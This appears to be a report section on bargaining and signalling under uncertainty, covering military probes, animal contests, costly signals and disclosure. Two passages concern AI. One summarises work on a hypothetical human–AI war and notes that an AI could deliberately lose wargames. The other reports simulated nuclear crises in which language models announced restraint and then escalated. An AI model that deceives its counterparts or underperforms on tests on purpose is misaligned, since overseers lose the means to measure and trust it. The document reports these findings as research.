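A probe is a small test of the rival's defences, such as a raid on one border post, from which the challenger can withdraw. Suppose a strong rival repels a probe 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, and the challenger initially considers both types equally likely. Assume for now that the challenger loses nothing by probing and that the probe leaves both sides as strong as before.

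Suppose 100 strong rivals and 100 weak ones are each probed once. The strong rivals repel 90 probes and the weak ones repel 30, so 90 of the 120 failed probes are against strong rivals. The other 80 probes succeed, and only 10 of those are against strong rivals.

| | Rival repels the probe | Probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival is strong | 75% | 12.5% |
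| Challenger's best offer | 60 | 20 |
| Challenger's expected result | 40 | 70 |

Without a probe, the challenger expects 40 whichever offer it makes, because the rival has an even chance of being strong, which is the threshold for the risky offer. With a probe, it expects 40 in 60% of cases and 70 in the rest, an average of 52. The probe is therefore worth up to 12, and the challenger should not send one if it would lose more than that in men, equipment or goodwill. A probe that was never wrong would raise the average to 60, a gain of 20 rather than 12.

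A probe is useful only if its result could change the offer. If the challenger already thinks the rival is 90% likely to be strong, a successful probe lowers that to about 56%, which still favours the safe offer, so the challenger offers 60 whatever the result. With the odds used here, a probe is useful only if the initial chance of a strong rival is between 25% and 87.5%.

Better information for the challenger can raise or lower the risk of a fight. When the chance of a strong rival is 50%, a challenger without a probe makes the safe offer and never fights. With a probe, it offers 20 after a success. In one in eight of those cases the rival is strong and refuses, so the overall risk of a fight rises from zero to 5%. When the chance of a strong rival is 30%, a challenger without a probe gambles on offering 20 and fights 30% of the time. With a probe, it makes the safe offer after a repulse,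 and the risk falls to 3%.

### When the rival knows it is being tested

These figures assume that the rival does not react to the probe. A rival that sees the probe coming can work out what the challenger will conclude from it. A weak rival gets 60 if it repels the probe and only 20 if it doesn't. If it can rush all its troops to the border post and raise its chance of a repulse from 30% to 90%, it gains 24 on average, so it will do this whenever moving the troops loses it less than that. Once every weak rival does the same, both types repel 90% of probes, and the challenger is back at even odds and an expected result of 40. The challenger could instead probe several places at once, or strike without warning, since a weak rival cannot concentrate its troops everywhere.

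A strong rival may prefer to let a probe succeed. In the running example it has no reason to, because it gets 60 whether it settles or fights. But a rival may benefit from feigning weakness if being underestimated would help it win, perhaps by drawing the challenger into a trap. A model discussed under the reasons to hide strength shows this. A strong rival might also keep its best defences in reserve because defending one border post is not worth revealing them. Suppose strong rivals hold back in half the cases where they could have repelled the probe. After a successful probe, the chance that the rival is strong is then 44% instead of 12.5%, and the value of the probe drops from 12 to 3.

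A challenger learns more about what a rival can do from seeing it succeed than from seeing it fail. A rival that repels a raid had the means to do so, but it may have used everything it had or been lucky, so it might not be able to do the same along the whole border. A rival that fails may have been unable to do better, or it may have chosen not to. Seeing more failures doesn't help the challenger distinguish between the two if the rival has the same reason to hold back each time. Software has an equivalent problem, which this report covers in its discussion of agents that read each other's code. Any finite record of a program's behaviour also fits other programs that would act differently on an input nobody has tried.

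The challenger may also see a defence without recognising it. An army that knows nothing of radar sees only some masts on a coast, and a beginner at chess sees all of a strong player's pieces but misses most of the threats. Someone who could not build a defence often doesn't know what it would look like, and is likely to count only the parts that seem familiar. Weak observers therefore tend to underestimate strong rivals, which is more dangerous than overestimating them when a challenger is choosing an offer.

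Past results partly solve this problem because an observer can count them without understanding them. A chess beginner can learn who is likely to win by reading a list of tournament results. But those games had to be played first, and a similar record for violent disputes would require actual fights.

### How animals assess each other

Animals have to decide when to give up a fight over territory, food or a mate. Biologists call an animal's fighting ability its resource-holding potential. Under mutual assessment, an animal compares its own ability with its rival's and retreats once it judges itself the weaker. Under self-assessment, it knows only its own condition and persists until it reaches its own limit of energy or time. The weaker animal usually gives up first in both cases, so an observer can't tell which rule the animals followed just from who won.

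The standard model of mutual assessment is the sequential assessment game, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in 1983 in *Evolution of fighting behaviour*. In this model, a fight is a series of rounds. Each round does both animals some harm and gives each a noisy observation of their relative strength. The animal keeps a running average of its observations and gives up when the average falls below a threshold. The threshold starts very low, because a few observations could easily be wrong, and rises as the fight continues, so a smaller apparent disadvantage is then enough to make the animal retreat.

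Fights between closely matched animals last longest because a small difference in strength takes more rounds to detect. Suppose the difference is half the size of the typical error in one observation. After one round, the weaker animal has a 31% chance of thinking it is the stronger. If it averages its observations over 16 rounds, the chance falls to about 2%. If the difference is five times smaller, reaching the same confidence takes 25 times as many rounds, or 400. Each round uses energy, so an animal will usually act on less certainty than that.

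*The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* uses a related rule in a later model. Each animal keeps a running total of the evidence that it is the weaker one and updates it every round with a noisy estimate of relative strength. The total tends to fall for the stronger animal and rise for the weaker. In an earlier model, from *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981), animals can also learn about each other only by fighting. The model predicts short contests when the animals lose a lot by fighting compared with what the winner gains, when one round reveals a lot about ability, and when the animals differ greatly.

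Enquist, Leimar and colleagues tested the sequential assessment game on a cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*, in a 1990 paper. They staged fights between males with varying differences in weight. Males of similar weight fought for longer and were more likely to progress from displays to biting and mouth wrestling, much as the model predicts.

Taylor and Elwood warned in *The mismeasure of animal contests* (2003) that the link between size difference and fight duration is weaker evidence of mutual assessment than it looks. Researchers had commonly treated shorter fights between unevenly matched animals as a sign of mutual assessment, but self-assessment produces the same pattern. Suppose every animal has a strength between 0 and 10 and gives up after that many minutes, regardless of its rival's strength. A fight between animals of strength 8 and 9 lasts eight minutes, and one between animals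 of strength 2 and 9 lasts two. When the difference is bigger, the loser tends to be weaker and so gives up sooner. If strengths are spread evenly and animals meet at random, the correlation between difference and duration is −0.5.

Researchers can tell the two rules apart by looking at the loser's and the winner's ability separately. In this example, an animal of strength 4 fights for four minutes whether its opponent has strength 5 or 9 if it judges only its own strength. Under mutual assessment, it should give up sooner against the stronger opponent. This comparison can mislead if fights cause injuries, because a stronger winner does more damage and drives the loser to its limit faster. The winner's strength then shortens the fight even though the loser never estimated it.

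Observers can easily think an animal is assessing its rival when it isn't. According to Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, rival males of the spider *Metellina mengei* pause while grappling and stretch out their very long front legs, apparently to compare them. But the winner's size had no effect on how long the contest lasted, so each male seems to have judged only himself.

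Later work has moved further from the assumption that animals normally size each other up. In *All by myself?*, a meta-analysis of studies of animal contests, Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019) found stronger support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment. *Further mismeasures of animal contests* (2019) objects to sorting each species into one category, and argues that a species, an individual or even a single contest can involve different kinds of assessment. Animals that do respond to a rival's strength may do so without much thought, as Fawcett and Mowles (2013) point out in *Assessments of fighting ability need not be cognitively complex*. An animal that becomes less aggressive when pushed hard will tend to retreat from stronger rivals without estimating their strength.

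One reason self-assessment might be common is that information about a rival is useful only if it could change what the animal does. Moore and colleagues (2008) note that theory predicts fighting without assessment of the opponent when animals risk heavy losses for a resource with great value for their future reproduction. Retreating may be so bad for such an animal that it should fight on against almost any rival. Animals may also lack a cue that is both easy to read and hard for a weak rival to fake.

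### Learning by fighting

States can also learn from fighting, but unlike most animals they can make offers between battles. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), Branislav Slantchev modelled two sides that bargain while they fight and are uncertain about the distribution of power. They learn from battles, whose results he assumes neither side can fake, and from each other's offers and refusals, which either side can use to mislead. Fighting stops being useful once it no longer provides information. His principle of convergence is that the two sides' expectations are then close enough for a settlement, usually well before either is beaten.

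Suppose the earlier probe is a battle. The odds that the rival is strong start even and triple with each rival victory, so two victories in a row bring the probability to 90%. Above 87.5%, one more result would not change the challenger's offer, so it might as well offer 60 now and save the cost of another battle. The challenger has not lost the war and still sees a 10% chance that the rival is weak. This fits Slantchev's point that a side can start fighting without expecting to win and stop without expecting to be defeated.

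In his model, offers and refusals reveal even more than battles do. A refusal is informative because a rival that refuses an offer during a war must fight another battle. Suppose the challenger offers 20 now and would offer 60 after the next battle, and that a rival which loses that battle gets nothing. A weak rival that survives 30% of the time can expect at most 18 by refusing, so it takes the 20. A strong rival that survives 90% of the time can expect up to 54, so it refuses. If a weak rival could wait for the better offer without fighting, it could refuse as easily as a strong one, and the challenger would learn nothing from the refusal.

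In Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), the sides also make offers between rounds of fighting, and each round carries a risk of military collapse. An uninformed state can start with a low offer and raise it as the war goes on. Rivals with poor prospects settle early, and those that hold out reveal that they are stronger or find fighting less costly. Powell considers uncertainty about costs as well as about power, so a state may learn from a long war how much its opponent is willing to suffer without learning much about who would win.

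Rivals can learn this way only if the war can stop partway, because neither side can revise its offer if the first exchange decides everything. Battles may also change the balance of strength they reveal, since an army may lose much of its strength in proving it. Slantchev's assumption that neither side can manipulate battlefield results is best read as an approximation, because a commander can still hold back reserves, even though a battle is much harder to fake than a border skirmish.

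### People and AI systems

If Goldstein is right, almost every method described so far would be harder to use between humanity and AI systems. He points out in his 2024 paper that people measure AI systems mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and that no obvious rule converts a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. The capability ratio has the same problem, but Carroll and Kenkel could improve on it because they had a long record of disputes to learn from. There has never been a war between people and AI systems to provide similar evidence.

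The fighting might also be unfamiliar. Goldstein imagines a struggle over information or parts of the internet rather than territory, in which biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on one side. AI systems could make decisions in nanoseconds, but it is hard to say how much that would help them. Their strategies emerge from training, not from a designer's plan, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising in a new setting.

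Goldstein considers the objection that all this makes power hard to estimate without making the two sides disagree about it. The objection is serious because, in the bargaining model, avoiding war depends more on the two sides agreeing about their chances than on their being right. A difficulty that affects both sides in the same way therefore need not cause a war. For example, if each side puts its chance of winning at 50% and would lose the equivalent of 20% of the stakes by fighting, both would accept an equal split, even if one side's true chance is 80%.

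He has several replies. One is that the two sides may reason differently from the same evidence. Another is that people may be overconfident, because many doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents and might assume that victory is certain. That alone could prevent a deal. If fighting costs each side 20, people certain of victory would demand at least 80, while an AI side that correctly put its own chance of winning at 50% would demand at least 30.

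His third reply, that bluffing may have an unusually large effect when there is so much uncertainty to begin with, needs more support. Greater uncertainty does increase the temptation to bluff, so it may lead to more bluffing. If the gain from peace is split evenly, a weak rival in the running example gains 40 by passing for strong, compared with only 10 if the possible chances of winning were 50% and 60%. But a bluff works only if the listener at least partly believes it, and rational listeners ignore an unsupported claim of strength, however uncertain they were beforehand.

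A developer can also run copies of its own AI system through the same simulated conflict thousands of times, which no state can do with an enemy's army. Goldstein recommends wargames, benchmarks for abilities relevant to military conflict, and more research into how AI systems work internally. Wargames could supply some of the missing record of outcomes, but they would be less informative about a system outside the developer's control, and a system with a reason to look weak could lose on purpose.

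## Costly signals of strength and resolve

A strong rival has a reason to help the challenger estimate its power, because it would rather settle for 80 than fight for 60. Simply claiming to be strong isn't enough. The strong rival needs either evidence that no weak rival could fake (covered in the next section) or a costly signal, which is an action that a weak rival could take but would lose more than it gained by taking.

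### When a signal separates strong from weak

A signal separates strong rivals from weak ones if a strong rival gains by sending it and a weak one loses by copying it. Suppose that in the running example the two sides split the gain from peace evenly, and the challenger treats any rival that sends no signal as weak.

| | Strong rival | Weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| Result if the challenger thinks it is strong | 80 | 80 |
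| Result if the challenger thinks it is weak | 60, by fighting | 40, by settling |
| Most it would pay to be thought strong | 20 | 40 |

A strong rival that sends no signal is offered 40, refuses and fights, which earns it 60. It would get 80 if it were recognized as strong, so it will send the signal only if doing so costs at most 20. A weak rival would accept the offer of 40, so it gains 40 by passing for strong, and only a cost of at least 40 will deter it from sending the signal.

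A signal that costs both types the same cannot meet both conditions. If it costs 10, both types want to send it and the challenger learns nothing. If it costs 30, only a weak rival would want to send it, and if it costs 50, neither would. The signal has to cost a strong rival less than a weak one. Suppose a large military exercise costs a well-trained army 10 and a badly trained one 50. A strong rival that holds the exercise ends up with 70, which is better than fighting, while a weak one that copied it would end up with 30 instead of 40. The exercise wastes 10, compared with the 40 that the fight it prevents would have wasted.

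A strong rival has less need to be seen as strong than a weak one does, because fighting is a better fallback for it. The same is true of a rival that would lose little by fighting. In the earlier example, where the rival's loss from a fight is either 5 or 40, an even split would give the rival with the smaller loss a gain of 12.5 from being recognised, and the rival with the larger loss a gain of 17.5 from passing for it.

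All this assumes that a strong rival gets a share of the gain from peace. If the challenger instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a strong rival gets 60 whether or not the challenger recognises its strength, so it will spend nothing on a signal. A weak rival would still spend up to 40, because appearing strong raises the offer it receives from 20 to 60. Reich (2022) notes in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* that Wolton (2019) studied a similar difficulty in a model where one side spends money to show its strength and the other responds with a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

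### Must an honest signal be wasteful?

The economist Michael Spence introduced this kind of reasoning in 1973 with a model of the job market. Employers in the model can see whether applicants have a degree but not how able they are. If able students find studying easier, a degree can be worth the effort for them but not for others. Spence assumed that education did not make workers more productive, so its only function in the model was to inform employers.

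Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle. A peacock's train is a burden to grow and carry, and Zahavi argued that peahens can rely on it as a signal because only a healthy male can bear that burden. Other biologists disputed the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he took to show that any honest signal of quality must be a handicap. Many people have since come to believe that a signal is honest because it is wasteful.

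Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, explain that Grafen's model does not imply that honest senders must bear a cost. The model does show that the signal must be relatively less costly for high-quality senders, but Spence's theory already contained that point. The cost that a liar would bear keeps a signal honest. In the running example, an exercise that cost a strong army nothing and a weak one 50 would separate them. It would still do so if the strong army benefited from it, perhaps because its troops needed the training anyway. An exercise that cost both armies 10 would be wasteful and uninformative.

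Számadó and colleagues tested the two ideas against each other with 196 students in Budapest. A sender of high or low quality chose between two signals, and a receiver then decided whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 forints. The receiver did well by giving it only to high-quality senders. In different versions, high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger signal, sent it free, or received 100 forints for sending it. The researchers separately varied whether the stronger signal cost the same as the weaker one, 1,500 forints more for everyone, or 1,500 more for low-quality senders but only 200 more for high-quality senders.

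Only the third version meets the two conditions for separation, because the resource is worth more than 200 and less than 1,500. Számadó and colleagues found that these differences affected honesty much more than the price honest senders paid. In the third version, communication was highly honest even when high-quality senders earned money by signalling.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways in which leaders can make a threat costly. They can sink costs by spending something now that they will not get back whatever happens. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making the threat in public so that voters will punish them for not carrying it out. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

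Sunk costs can reveal how much a rival values the prize. Suppose the rival holds a province that is worth 200 to it if it is eager and 50 if it is indifferent. Either type would have an even chance of winning a fight over the province, and fighting would cost it 60. The challenger will seize the province unless it thinks the rival is eager. An eager rival would fight to get it back, because fighting is worth 100 − 60 = 40 to it. An indifferent rival would give up the province and get 0, because fighting is worth 25 − 60 = −35 to it.

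Being thought eager is therefore worth 160 to the eager rival and only 50 to the indifferent one. A signal that costs both the same amount, anywhere between 50 and 160, separates them because only the eager one gains by sending it. Such a sunk cost reveals resolve. This is consistent with the earlier result, in which strong and weak rivals valued a settlement equally and differed only in what they could get by fighting. If the two rivals here valued the province equally and differed in power, the weaker one would again have more to gain from the signal.

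A tied-hands signal can change what a rival will do as well as reveal what it wants. Suppose the rival publicly vows to defend the province and would lose 50 by breaking its word. If the challenger attacks anyway, even an indifferent rival will fight, because it would lose only 35 by fighting. The vow makes the threat credible without showing whether the rival is eager or indifferent.

The vow also has to be risky to reveal resolve. If it always kept the challenger away, an indifferent rival would make it too and keep a province worth 50 at no risk. But suppose the challenger attacks with probability r despite the vow. The indifferent rival then expects 50(1 − r) − 35r, which is negative if r is above about 59%, so only an eager rival will make the vow above that level.

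In the equilibria of Fearon's 1997 models, leaders never bluff by tying their hands or sinking costs and then backing down when challenged. But a leader who has tied their hands cannot easily retreat if the opponent stands firm. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports Fearon's conclusion that tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

After 1945, the United States needed to convince others that it would go to war to defend distant interests. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the proposed solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state could make such commitments more believable by tying its hands.

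### Mobilising troops

Mobilisation is the usual example of a sunk cost in this literature, but calling up an army also makes a state more likely to win. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2004) argues that this makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down, so mobilisation ties a state's hands even if no voters are watching.

When neither attacking nor defending brings an advantage, Slantchev's formula makes each side's chance of winning equal to its share of all the troops mobilised. Suppose the defender has spent 4 on troops, and the challenger values the territory at 30 and would lose 16 by fighting. If the challenger also spends 4, it has an even chance of winning and a fight is worth 15 − 16, or −1, so it would back down if the defender resisted. If the challenger spends 12, its chance rises to 75% and a fight is worth 22.5 − 16, or 6.5, so it would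 fight.

The challenger loses the 12 whatever happens next. It ends up with 18 if the defender gives way, −5.5 if they fight and −12 if it backs down. Staying at home would have been better for it than fighting, but that is no longer possible by the time it learns that the defender will resist.

In Slantchev's model, both sides know each other's troop levels, but the defender does not know how much the challenger values the territory. Mobilising reveals the challenger's resolve and also adds to its power, by an amount the defender can see. Challengers that care little about the territory do not mobilise, and those that care a great deal mobilise so heavily that the defender gives up. War comes from the challengers in between, which mobilise enough to make fighting worthwhile for themselves but not enough to make the defender back down.

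The pattern qualifies Banks's result, mentioned earlier, which links a higher value for war to a higher risk of it. Banks assumed that the parties could not change their chances of winning during the crisis. Slantchev's model also suggests another way private information can lead to war. Uncertainty leads the two sides to mobilise, and by the time they fight they may have no important secrets left, so a mediator who helped them exchange information at that stage would be too late.

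### Fighting with one hand behind your back

Strength is harder to signal than resolve because the obvious methods are at least as attractive to weak states as to strong ones. Reich proposes that a strong state can deliberately weaken itself to signal its strength. A weak state will hesitate to adopt a handicap that does little harm to a strong army but a great deal to a weak one.

The running example shows this if the rival makes the final demand. A challenger expects 40 from fighting a weak rival, so a weak rival can safely demand 60. A strong rival can demand all 100, because the challenger expects nothing from fighting it. But a weak rival will also demand 100 unless the challenger sometimes responds by fighting. If the challenger fights with probability f, a weak rival that demands 100 expects 100(1 − f) + 20f, which falls to the safe 60 when f is one half. The challenger must therefore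 fight strong rivals half the time to deter weak ones from bluffing.

Suppose the rival can leave some of its best weapons at home. Doing so lowers a strong rival's chance of winning from 80% to 75%, and a weak one's from 40% to 15%. The challenger now expects 5 from fighting a handicapped strong rival, so the rival demands 95. A weak rival that copied it would expect 95(1 − f) − 5f, which falls to 60 when f, the chance of a fight, is 35%. This chance is lower than it would be without the handicap because a handicapped weak rival does worse in a fight. The strong rival expects 81 on average, compared with 80 without the handicap, so it gains by disarming slightly.

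In this example the strong rival has to lower its demand a little. In Reich's model it does not, and the handicap also solves a problem that arises when the challenger would never want to fight the strongest types. The challenger then cannot credibly threaten to reject their demands, so weaker types can safely make the same demands. When handicaps are available, stronger types adopt larger ones, and the challenger can infer a rival's strength from the size of its handicap. Some risk of war remains, because without it a weak type could adopt a strong type's handicap and never suffer from it.

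Reich's historical example is the Emancipation Proclamation. In July 1862, after a series of Union defeats, Abraham Lincoln proposed to declare slaves in Confederate territory free, partly to damage the Confederacy. His secretary of state, William Seward, warned that Britain and France would see this as an act of desperation and might intervene. Lincoln waited until the Union won a battle, at Antietam in September. Reich treats the delay as a handicap, because the Union held back a useful weapon to show that it could win without it.

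The case shows that politicians reasoned this way, but not that the signal worked. Even after Antietam, British newspapers mocked the Proclamation as a last card, and two leading ministers renewed their calls for action. The victory was itself evidence of strength, so it is hard to tell how much the waiting added. The theory also requires the handicap to hurt the strong less than the weak, which will be true of some weapons and not others.

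### When cheap talk is informative

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can still carry information if the speaker and listener want similar things.

Suppose a scout knows how many enemy battalions are approaching, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The general wants to send exactly as many battalions as the enemy has. The scout, who will do some of the fighting, wants 10 more. The general cannot rely on an exact number, because the scout would add 10 to it. But the scout can honestly report whether the enemy has more or fewer than 30. If the report is "fewer", the general sends 15, the average of that range, and if it is "more", the general sends 65. A scout who has seen 29 battalions wants 39, which is slightly closer to 15 than to 65, so the scout has no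 reason to lie. If the scout wanted 25 or more extra battalions, no report would be credible.

The two sides in a dispute want opposite things when they divide the prize, but both want to avoid a fight, so talk can sometimes convey information. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2024), Trager finds that a state can convince its opponent that it is more resolved by making a larger demand, even though the demand itself is a costless signal. This happens when both sides benefit from avoiding conflict, unlike in the take-it-or-leave-it game, and when a high demand might not succeed. States in the model still offer compromises, although doing so makes the opponent think they would concede even more. Such talk often lowers the chance of conflict.

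That result limits the scope of Fearon's earlier finding that announcements make no difference. He derived that finding from a model in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, which is also the case where a strong rival gains nothing by telling the truth. Talk can also become more believable when the speaker will need to be believed again, but it is then no longer purely cheap talk, because lying would damage the speaker's reputation.

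### Bluffing with a soft shell

Mantis shrimps live in cavities in rock or coral and defend them with clubbed limbs that can seriously injure or kill an opponent. They threaten intruders by spreading these limbs. For a few days after moulting, a mantis shrimp's shell is too soft for it to strike or survive a fight. Robert Steger and Roy Caldwell reported in *Science* in 1983 that newly moulted animals threaten intruders anyway, and that the bluff often works.

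If soft and hard mantis shrimp residents both threaten, the display does not help an intruder tell them apart. The intruder stays away because most residents it might meet are dangerous. Suppose it would gain 50 by attacking a soft resident and lose 30 by attacking a hard one. It should retreat as long as fewer than 37.5% of the residents that threaten it are soft. Soft residents can bluff because they are rare, since a mantis shrimp spends only a small part of its life moulting. If bluffers became common, intruders would do better to attack.

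Retaliation is the other limit on bluffing. The display takes little effort, but if the intruder attacks, a newly moulted animal that is still soft is in far more danger than a hard one would be. The same kind of deterrent keeps weak states from copying a handicap. It does not stop newly moulted animals from bluffing, perhaps because losing their shelter while soft would also be very dangerous.

### How people respond to costly signals

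In experiments, people send costly signals much as the theory predicts but do not always respond to them that way. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments on sunk costs. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely than others to sink costs. But contrary to the senders' expectations, receivers were about equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. The game had a single separating equilibrium, so fully rational receivers would have treated the payment as a reliable sign of resolve. Even without payment, the threat deterred 51% of receivers in an online experiment and 56% in a laboratory.

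The payment in those experiments was small, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In his later study, Quek varied its size and added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are costs that the sender pays now and can recover by carrying out the threat. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel from Guantánamo, which reduced what it stood to lose in a war without improving its chances of winning.

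Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatened war over territory and rate how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A sunk cost of 2 did not make the threat more believable, which fits the earlier experiments, but a cost of 10 did. Tied hands showed the same pattern. For instalment costs, even the difference between 0 and 10 could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may count against the sender, because the sender could have paid more and chose not to.

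The first column gives a reason not to compare one kind of cost with another. All four of its threats carry no cost, so they describe the same situation in different words, but their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That difference is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost. The respondents were also onlookers with nothing to lose by being wrong.

Receivers can also make the opposite mistake. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested promises that took more or less effort to send. People trusted the more laborious promises more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked receivers directly, they did not say that they expected those promises to be more reliable.

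### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcement carried no penalty, even if false, but opponents remembered earlier mismatches between announcements and actions.

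Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini 50% of the time. Claude's announcements were less reliable at higher stakes. They matched its actions in 84% of its low-level moves. In the middle of the range, where moves became nuclear, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and at the highest levels 60% were. Its opponents had a record of these mismatches but failed to adjust.

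GPT-5.2 illustrates how a record of restraint can mislead. In games without a deadline it announced restraint and showed it, and it lost every game against the other models. Under a deadline it won 75% of them. In one such game it announced a sharp escalation on turn 18 and did much less, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19. Its opponent had just cited its habit of threatening more than it did. (A random accident built into the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out war.)

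Actions were not very persuasive either. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts, threats and strikes, for which he could observe the response. Opponents reduced their level of violence after 25% of these actions, and after only 18% of those at the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. The few threats that deterred opponents came mostly from models that had already carried out a threat.

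These figures are weak evidence about how well the models read signals. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, whatever its opponent did and however badly it was losing. A player that never concedes has little reason to work out whether its opponent is bluffing. The scenarios may have encouraged this, since in several of them the models were told that backing down would invite further challenges, and each pair played each scenario only once. Payne also found that two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, still escalated to nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7.

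## Demonstrating strength and reasons to hide it

A costly signal works only while the stakes are small enough. An exercise that would cost a weak rival 50 deters it from bluffing when a successful bluff earns 40, but not when it earns 400. A demonstration has no such limit, because a rival that lacks the capability cannot produce it. A country without a long-range missile cannot fly one across an ocean while its neighbours track the flight, however much it would gain.

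Economists have argued that strong rivals who can prove their strength this way will all do so, and that weaker rivals will then be unable to hide their strength either. Yet states go to great lengths to hide some of their best weapons, often because a weapon works less well once the other side has seen it.

### How silence comes to mean weakness

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the argument, known as unravelling, in separate papers in 1981. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of rival, with a 40%, 60% or 80% chance of winning. Each side would lose 20 by fighting, and the two sides split the gain from peace evenly, so a rival gets 40, 60 or 80 if the challenger knows it is weak, medium or strong. Each rival can prove its strength without losing anything, but can't prove a strength it doesn't have. A rival that stays silent gets the average share of all the silent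 rivals.

If nobody shows anything, every rival gets 60. Strong rivals can get 80 by showing their evidence, so they do. The remaining silent rivals are medium or weak, and the challenger now offers them 50. Medium rivals can get 60 by proving their strength, so they do too. Only weak rivals stay silent, so the challenger can tell they are weak and offers them 40.

A strong rival could also show just enough to prove that it has at least medium strength. The challenger would then treat it as medium, because it would expect a strong rival to show more.

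This works only under several conditions, each of which can fail. The challenger must know that the rival has evidence, understand what the rival's silence implies, and be able to adjust its offer to small changes in what it believes. The rival must be able to show the evidence without giving up much, and it must gain from appearing stronger. Showing its strength must not make it weaker.

### Reasons to stay silent

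Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, mention three obstacles that earlier researchers identified. One, which Ronald Dye studied in 1985, is that the observer may not know whether any evidence exists. Suppose 70 in 100 rivals are strong, but only half the strong ones can prove it, perhaps because the others rely on a weapon they can use only once. The 35 with evidence show it. Of the 65 silent rivals, 35 are strong, so the challenger does best to offer every silent rival 60, the least a strong one will accept. A weak rival gets 60 instead of 40 because it can hide among strong rivals that have nothing to show.

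Another obstacle is that demonstrating strength can use up resources. If a demonstration uses up 15, a strong rival in the three-strength example still gains from it, but a medium rival would be left with 45, less than the 50 it gets by staying silent. The third obstacle is a naive observer. If the challenger kept offering 60 to silent rivals after the strong ones had revealed themselves, medium rivals would gain nothing by proving their strength.

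*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies observers with only a few possible responses. Suppose a challenger can only attack or withdraw, and rivals' chances of winning range evenly from 0 to 100%. With a fighting cost of 20, the challenger will attack unless it thinks the rival's chance is at least 80% on average. If every rival above 60% proves only that it is above 60%, the group averages 80% and the challenger withdraws. The strongest rivals have no reason to show more, because the challenger already withdraws. It also withdraws from a rival with a 65% chance, which it would attack if it knew the exact figure.

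### Choosing what to show or committing to a test

A rival could commit to taking a test and publishing the result, however bad, before it knows its own strength. This doesn't always improve on voluntary disclosure, where the rival decides what to show once it knows its strength. In the attack-or-withdraw example, voluntary disclosure already protects 40% of rivals, and no test could protect more, because any larger group would average less than 80%.

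Commitment can make a difference when there are more possible responses. Shishkin and colleagues give the example of a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. The product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants the product if its expected quality is at least 0.5, and the add-on as well if that expected quality is at least 0.75. The seller earns 1 from selling both.

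If the seller earns 0.5 from the product alone, it can do as well by choosing what to show as by committing to the best possible test. If it earns 0.6, the best test would sometimes recommend only the product even though its quality was above 0.75. A seller that knew the quality was that high would prove it exactly and sell the add-on too, so the test works only if the seller has committed to it. Shishkin and colleagues find that a sender needs no commitment if, under the best test, it could never get a better response by revealing the exact truth. When the seller earns 0.6 from the product alone, their solution implies an average profit of about 0.609 without commitment and 0.613 with it, compared with 0.40 if the seller always revealed the quality.

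A rival facing a final offer gains nothing by revealing its exact strength, but it may gain by revealing partial information. Suppose 30 in 100 rivals are strong. Without disclosure, the challenger offers 20, and rivals get 32 on average. Suppose instead that a trusted tester publicly identifies 40 of the 70 weak rivals. Half of the remaining 60 rivals are strong, which is just enough for the challenger to offer each of them 60. Nobody fights, the challenger still averages 56, and rivals average 44.

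Voluntary disclosure cannot achieve this with only two types, because no weak rival would admit its weakness and get 20 if it could stay silent and get 60. But Ali and colleagues prove that when there are many types and none is common, a sender can do almost as well by choosing what to show as by committing to any test. They assume that the sender never gains by revealing itself completely, that the observer can respond to any unexpected evidence by assuming a worst case, and that small changes in belief have limited effects.

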